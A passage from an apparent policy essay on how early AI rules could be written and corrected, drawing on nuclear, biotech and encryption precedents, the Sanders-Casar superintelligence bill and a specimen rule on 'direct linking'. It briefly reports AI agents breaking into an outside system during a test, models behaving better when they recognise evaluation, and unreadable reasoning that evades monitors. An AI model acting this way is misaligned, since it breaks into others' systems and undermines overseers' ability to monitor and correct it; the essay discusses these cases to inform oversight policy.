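The amount of compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to the estimates that Barnett cites. The control on intrusion software, by contrast, took more than eight years to get from an international agreement to an American rule. Even at the slowest of these rates, eight years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of:

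3⁸ ≈ 6,600

A model that needed 10,000 chips at the beginning would need about two at the end, for the same length of training.

This is probably too dramatic, because people with only a few chips benefit less from new techniques. Earlier research estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* can account for less than a 100-fold improvement in small models, and attributes most of the rest to techniques that work best in large ones. But METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which suggests that the law may be falling further behind.

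Nuclear rules were late too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, eight years before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, by Vermeer's count. Late rules could still help partly because enriched uranium remained hard to make. A late rule on an AI technique, however, might arrive after its inventors had published it.

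Governments can also act quickly when only a few officials need to agree. The Trump administration took Fable 5 off the market with one letter, and Leicht describes a recent executive order that would give the government about four weeks to examine new models before release. Such executive action avoids the slowness of statutes and treaties but is easier to get wrong. Leicht warns that these measures often start as overreach, and that some of it remains after officials back down.

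### There may be no misuser

Controls on weapons and encryption were mostly aimed at human enemies. But AI agents can do harm that nobody told them to do, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Lawmakers who wait for people to misuse AI might never act on that danger.

Biology offers a partial precedent, because the scientists at Asilomar wrote their rules mainly to prevent accidents. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) draws on the debate in biology and suggests that a technology could count as dual-use if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. Including negligence improves on waiting for misuse, but an AI system might still escape the control of people who had been careful.

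Biologists had another advantage, because a microbe doesn't change its behavior because someone is testing it. By 1979, experiments with *E. coli* had given the National Institutes of Health good reason to relax its rules. A test that finds no problems in an AI model is less reassuring, since the model may behave better when it recognizes a test. GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about how METR was evaluating it.

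An AI model may be dangerous even if nobody misuses it and it never visibly misbehaves. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help people build a harmful successor, even if it harms nobody itself. He thinks companies may be especially tempted to build such models because the danger is less obvious. But his definition might cover any very good coding model, so it would be hard to use in law to decide which models to regulate.

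Evidence of misuse is still a sensible trigger for regulating techniques whose main danger is fraud. For recurrent depth and recursive self-improvement, regulators would do better to look at incidents, how well people can monitor the systems, and how much of the research AI is doing.

### What does carry over

AI most resembles nuclear technology in how concentrated the industry is. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a small number of factories make virtually all the best AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know where to start.

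According to Hatz, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that the parallel has limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles a trained model, which anyone with the weights can copy. Barnett also expects chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene. He thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

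Incident reporting carries over well. It has been crucial to making nuclear power and aviation safer, and it works even if nobody knows beforehand which technique is dangerous. Hatz's review includes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a possible model. The board can compel people to give evidence about an accident but has no direct power to regulate.

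Licensing is harder to transfer to AI. Nuclear regulators expect an operator to show that certain risks stay below a set level, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. But nobody can yet estimate a new AI model's risks nearly as well as engineers can estimate a reactor's. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that a licensing system would keep expanding until governments controlled which research people could publish. This fear is more reasonable for licences to use a technique than for licences to release a model, because researchers spread techniques by publishing them.

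Some AI developers are willing to pause, as many biologists were. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small example. But a pause works only if nearly everyone observes it. Every laboratory observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, and a Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar. Biologists later called for similar restraint in using CRISPR to edit human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer reports that other researchers knew about his work and did not stop it, and that a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

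The scientist who broke the rule gained little by doing so. A company that secretly broke a pause on recursive self-improvement might gain a large lead over its competitors, so AI companies would have more reason to distrust one another than biologists did.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think the best precedents for AI are ordinary technologies such as the internet, where people responded to computer worms by improving software rather than restricting access to computers. They add that governments had to build the system for controlling nuclear weapons only once, but would have to keep extending their powers if they treated every powerful digital technology this way.

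Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI has so far affected jobs much as an ordinary technology would. He disagrees about risk, because AI systems can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary rules, including some that stop companies from selling their products.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the comparison with past technologies, arguing that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. But rejecting the comparison doesn't settle whether to restrict AI. The author thinks Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about policy, because slowing down defences while adversaries improve their attacks would be especially dangerous.

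*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but not in its physics. Someone who accepts this comparison could fear AI as much as nuclear weapons and still expect the methods used to control nuclear technology to work badly for AI.

Vermeer would choose a different precedent for each kind of AI. Nuclear-style controls might suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. Rules like those for genetic engineering might suit systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain. The looser rules of the internet might suit systems with minimal risks. He advises caution about copying the controls on encryption.

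Choosing a precedent for each technique seems better than looking for one precedent for all of AI. By Vermeer's criteria, a dangerous architecture that works only in the largest models would be closest to nuclear technology, while a dangerous prompt that anyone could copy would be closer to genetic engineering.

### The lesson people most often misapply

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material, not what physicists know. Governments also tried to keep that knowledge secret, with much less success. The lesson people usually draw, that the world controlled a dangerous technology by creating an agency to inspect it, is therefore probably the one they most often misapply to AI techniques. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, and Hatz finds that researchers often discuss it as a model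 too.

Röhrlich considers it too simple to say, as many people do, that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded governments to cooperate, so the bombings may not show that a serious AI disaster would have the same effect. The IAEA was created more than a decade after the war, and the United States proposed it partly to promote civilian nuclear technology and shape the new world order. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control, which it saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

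The IAEA's history is therefore a reasonable argument for inspecting chips and large training runs, but a poor one for banning a technique. Laser enrichment is a closer nuclear precedent for that question, and the American regulator refused even to make companies assess whether their enrichment method could help spread nuclear weapons.

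## How can an early rule be written so that it can be corrected?

Legislators who restrict an AI technique before anyone has misused it have to guess at some facts, and some guesses will be wrong. The rule may cover harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, or stay in force after the reason for it is gone. How easy these mistakes are to fix depends on what the rule applies to and on its provisions for revision.

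### Five forms of rule

Legislators who worry about unreadable reasoning could forbid a particular design, require that people can monitor whatever the model does, or ban models that can deceive their overseers. They could also make developers report their designs, or impose general duties on all large developers.

| Form of rule | What it catches wrongly | What it misses | How an inspector would check it |
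|---|---|---|---|
| Names a technique | Harmless systems that use it | Other ways to get the same effect | Examine the design, even before training |
| Sets an outcome | Safe systems that do badly on the test | Problems nobody thought to test for | Test the finished model |
| Bans a capability | Useful systems with the same ability | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Test the finished model |
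| Requires disclosure | Harmless designs, at the cost of some paperwork | Any danger that officials read about and ignore | Compare reports with records and interview staff |
| Regulates the developer | Harmless projects at large companies | Dangerous work at small ones | Read the company's accounts |

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

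Some writers compare AI companies to banks rather than drug companies, because a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous by managing it badly, while a drug company usually can't make a pill riskier once it has shipped. An AI company might guard its methods so poorly that a foreign government steals one, and a rule about models would not cover that. A rule that named the method could make matters worse, because a description precise enough for a law might reveal the secret.

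Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a company's spending is a more stable basis for a law than training compute. Legislators who use compute have to decide whether to count the computation that produced the training data, or a failed run that the company restarted from a saved copy. They also have to decide what happens if a covered model designs a more efficient architecture and the company uses that architecture to train a successor that falls below the threshold. A law based on spending also has to settle questions, such as how much of an engineer's salary counts as research, but accountants are used to answering them.

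A spending threshold works badly for cheap techniques. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 reasoning model. A company could pay for more than 160 such runs before reaching a $1 billion threshold. DeepSeek's total research costs were surely much higher, but a small company that copied its methods could stay well below the threshold.

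A rule on developers also determines only who must comply, so legislators need another kind of rule to specify what those companies must do. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, combines both kinds. It would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

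### Test the outcome or rule out the architecture?

In August 2026, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger started an online exchange with *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. He was writing mainly about agreements between companies, but legislators face the same choice about how to design a ban.

Hubinger proposed that companies use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Companies could meet this standard by any method, so a model with unreadable reasoning could pass if researchers could interpret its internal numbers well enough. If it failed, the company could improve its monitoring or go back to the old architecture. Hubinger thought people who disagreed about the value of readable reasoning could all accept the standard, since anyone who believes a new architecture is harmless should expect it to pass. He suggested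 starting with a joint statement or a transparency measure rather than a full ban.

One respondent thought this was better than nothing, but wanted companies to rule out such architectures before training as well. By the time a company can test a finished model, its staff have worked hard on it and have strong reasons to use it. Going back to the old architecture means paying for another training run. The company is more likely to try quick fine-tuning and argue that this has solved the problem, and the same dispute will start again with the next model.

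People will find it easier to persuade a company to remove an architecture from its next training run once they have clear evidence against it, because they have little else to persuade the company with.

But the evidence may take several generations of models to appear. Suppose the first model with a new architecture can do exactly as much hidden reasoning as an ordinary one. With each later generation, the amount grows by 30% under the new architecture and 10% under the old one. The ratio between them is then:

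After one generation: 1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18

After two: 1.18² ≈ 1.40

After three: 1.18³ ≈ 1.65

Suppose, using invented numbers, that tests can reliably detect only a difference of 50% or more. Nobody will have proof until the company has trained four models with the new architecture, and by then it may have no recent alternative.

This is a good reason to decide early about an architecture, but the example assumes that the new architecture is harmful. If hidden reasoning grew by 10% a generation under both designs, the first model would look the same, and a ban would give up a useful architecture with no benefit.

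People in the exchange also disagreed about whether a law could define what it was banning. One thought "unreadable reasoning" was too vague to enforce consistently and preferred Hubinger's test. Another pointed out that some architectures let a model take an unlimited number of hidden steps, a property with a precise mathematical definition. Both seem right, so legislators could ban the unlimited designs before training and use an outcome test for the rest.

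The person who wanted an early decision also suggested a milder version, in which companies would publish how well people can monitor their models and an outside organisation would check the results. Without a pass mark, companies would have less reason to manipulate the tests. A law could also require companies to report a new architecture before training starts. They would then know that they might have to give up the finished model, but they would be no more willing to do so.

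### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, is mainly a ban on capabilities. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently forbid any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and any system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

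The sponsors had already narrowed the first definition. WLRN reported that their early September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The press release for the finished bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance.

The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

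Ending the pause on a condition is less crude than setting a fixed date, but it makes the pause easier to manipulate. A president could prolong it by leaving jobs at the department empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

The bill's most serious problem is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen criticises it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

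The sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argues that, by their account, the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies are already developing. He also points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

His objection is strong, although the sponsors may have intended part of what he criticizes. Casar said the bill would immediately halt some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI "instead of humans". But a model that helps an engineer find errors in training code also speeds up AI research, and under the bill a court would have to decide whether it helps enough to be a crime.

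Other items on the list raise the same difficulty. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include a system's capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Read broadly, the deception item covers a program that bluffs at poker. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' worries about superintelligence, praised them for acting but called for "a more measured approach".

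Vague wording does more damage when the penalties are severe. Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain decision-makers who broke the law recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison. An engineer who can't tell whether a model "greatly" accelerates research will probably avoid borderline work, including useful work the bill's sponsors never meant to forbid.

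Some of the bill's remedies are easier to reverse than others. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, and could let the company reconnect it if the danger turned out to be small. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, and nobody could undo that unless a copy survived.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees support the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. That bill would need the definition that the larger bill lacks.

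### Capability rules with tests attached

OpenAI also wants to regulate capabilities, but with fewer outright bans. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for mandatory national rules that can change as the technology does. The rules would apply to a handful of well-resourced companies, whose duties would increase with their models' capabilities. He also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

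Lehane's essay doesn't specify a capability level at which a company would have to stop, so it is hard to tell how strict these rules would be. They would also leave OpenAI free to choose its own architectures. Lehane partly makes up for this by proposing that the law require developers to monitor their models for misbehaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. An architecture that made monitoring impossible would presumably fail that requirement.

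The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft law that the campaign group published on 4 December 2026, is stricter. It would require independent safety testing before anyone could use or deploy AI systems that pose threats such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and it would ban the most dangerous systems.

Requiring tests before a model's first use is better than requiring them before its release, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still inside the company. But the break-in happened during a test, so the law would also have to make testing safe.

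In its 2024 recommendations on the Senate's AI roadmap, the Future of Life Institute said developers of the most advanced systems should have to prove them suitable for release. An inconclusive test would then keep a model off the market, which makes more sense for a model that might help people build biological weapons than for one that might help them write spam.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applies only once a model has dangerous properties, companies have a reason not to look for them. Independent testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because evaluators still need the companies' help.

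### Five ways to make a rule correctable

Legislators can build corrections into any of these rules, and they have tried each of the following devices in other fields.

An expiry date ends a rule automatically unless legislators renew it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two. The National Security Agency used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, an approaching expiry date helped force Congress to end it. The expiry dates therefore worked poorly until the public knew about the programme.

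Opponents of AI regulation also favor expiry dates. A House draft from June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Ball's model law, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, proposed a three-year "learning period".

An if-then trigger brings a rule into force when a specified event occurs. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, American regulators may not approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after rats that ate large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours, the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Later research suggested that the rats' tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in people,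 and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000. The trigger made regulators act before any people were known to have been harmed, but it worked badly because it didn't let them consider the dose or how the cancer arose.

Anthropic's draft bill from October 2026 has the opposite weakness. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. An architecture that slowly made models harder to monitor might never meet this test, because the danger would not be imminent at any single moment.

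Legislators can also put details in a list that an agency may amend. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and officials can add a drug or move one without a new law. Since 1984 they have been able to add a drug temporarily in an emergency. The system has worked well for adding drugs but badly for relaxing controls. Marijuana stayed in the strictest schedule for more than 50 years, despite repeated petitions to move it.

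California's SB 1047 would have had the opposite problem, because it wrote a figure into the law, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* argues that DeepSeek's cheap model made this figure more or less obsolete within months, and that California would have needed a new bill to change it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. They accept that this gives unelected officials a lot of power, and would limit that power by narrowing what the agency can decide and keeping the agency answerable to Congress and the White House.

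A research exemption lets people continue to study something the law restricts. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but exempted some encryption research and security testing. The exemptions were so narrow that researchers still feared lawsuits. In 2001, the computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a conference paper after a threat from the music industry, though he presented the work later. The law also allows the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions every three years, and this process eventually produced a much broader exemption for good-faith security research in 2015, 17 years after the law passed.

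Finally, a duty to publish evidence lets outsiders find mistakes in a regulator's reasoning. In 1973, a federal appeals court sent back limits on air pollution from new cement plants, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not disclosed its test data in time for companies to comment. The companies got their chance to object, the agency explained the limits more fully, and the court upheld them in 1975. This worked well, although critics blame such duties for slowing regulation. Export controls are largely exempt from these duties, so the government could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 without publishing its evidence.

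### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock think governments should hold back most restrictions for now and concentrate on preparing to act. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws, so they can't wait for certainty.

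In the meantime, Winter and Bullock would require companies to report on their models, publish their safety policies and accept independent audits. They think this would cost companies very little. For example, the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

They would also protect more whistleblowers. California's law on advanced AI protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if assessing or managing such risks is part of their job. Other state law protects people who report illegal conduct, but a company that secretly adopts an unreadable architecture may not be breaking any law, so an engineer who reported it might have no protection.

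"Radical" refers to the amount of spending. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on these preparations, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost.

Libertarians such as Thierer would rely on existing law and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reply that few people would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that governments will certainly regulate AI if it becomes about as important to armies as nuclear weapons are. A government that has prepared is less likely to regulate in a panic.

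Other critics want strict rules immediately, such as a licensing scheme that approves only AI systems already proven safe. Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. They also argued in April 2026 that sweeping bans had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and so far none has.

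The exchange on unreadable reasoning points to a weakness in Winter and Bullock's plan. They accept that strong rules may become necessary once serious dangers appear, but by then companies may depend on an architecture, so a government that waits can lose some of its options.

The argument for almost unlimited spending also goes too far. By that reasoning, a small chance of an enormous benefit would justify nearly any project, including ones that compete for the same few experts. Officials may also be tempted to use emergency powers outside emergencies. Winter and Bullock expect a well-informed government to be less heavy-handed, which is plausible but depends on who is in charge.

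For most techniques, their approach still seems better than an early ban. The exception is a technique that companies would find very hard to abandon later, because a narrow restriction on it can preserve more options than it removes.

### A specimen rule

Suppose developers invent "direct linking", in which copies of a model pass their internal numbers straight to one another instead of writing messages. Linked copies work much faster, but people can't read what passes between them. Nobody has misused the technique. A rule on it might look like this:

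| Clause | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. "Direct linking" means any method by which AI models exchange information in a form that people cannot read. | Developers will make a small change to the technique and call it something else. |
| 2. This rule applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year. | The rule will burden small companies. |
| 3. A developer must notify the agency 60 days before it starts training a model to use direct linking. | Regulators will hear about the technique only when the model is finished. |
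| 4. A developer may use direct linking only if an independent evaluator finds that monitors catch planted misbehaviour as often as they do when models exchange written messages. | A ban will outlaw harmless versions. |
| 5. Clause 4 does not apply to research with up to ten linked copies and no internet access. | Nobody will be able to find out that the rule is a mistake. |
| 6. If linked models attack an outside system, the agency may suspend all direct linking for 90 days. If three developers pass the test in clause 4, that clause ends. | Officials will react too slowly to bad news and ignore good news. |
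| 7. After 30 days of public comment, the agency may change the numbers in clauses 2, 3 and 5, or narrow clause 1. Only Congress may widen clause 1. | The details will go out of date, or officials will expand their own powers. |
| 8. Every six months, the agency must publish the evidence for and against this rule, without trade secrets. | Outsiders cannot check the government's reasons. |
| 9. This rule ends after two years unless Congress renews it. | Early restrictions stay in force long after anyone needs them. |

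Clause 1 of the specimen is too broad. It would cover the many chatbots that use a small model to turn a picture into numbers for the main model, although hardly anyone considers this dangerous. Under clause 7, the agency could exempt them in little more than a month. If the definition were written into the law itself, companies would have to wait for Congress to change it.

Other parts of the rule are guesses. Ten copies may be too few for useful research, or enough to do harm. A company that spends $900 million a year would fall below the spending threshold and could use direct linking freely. The agency can adjust both numbers, but only if it has staff who notice the problem.

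The two-year limit also carries a risk. If Congress is deadlocked when the two years are up, the rule will end even if the evidence by then shows that direct linking is dangerous. There is still good reason to have a limit, because an unnecessary extension can make a restriction worse than waiting, as in the earlier calculation. Legislators who fear a deadlock could let the agency extend the rule once, for six months, if it has published new evidence of harm.
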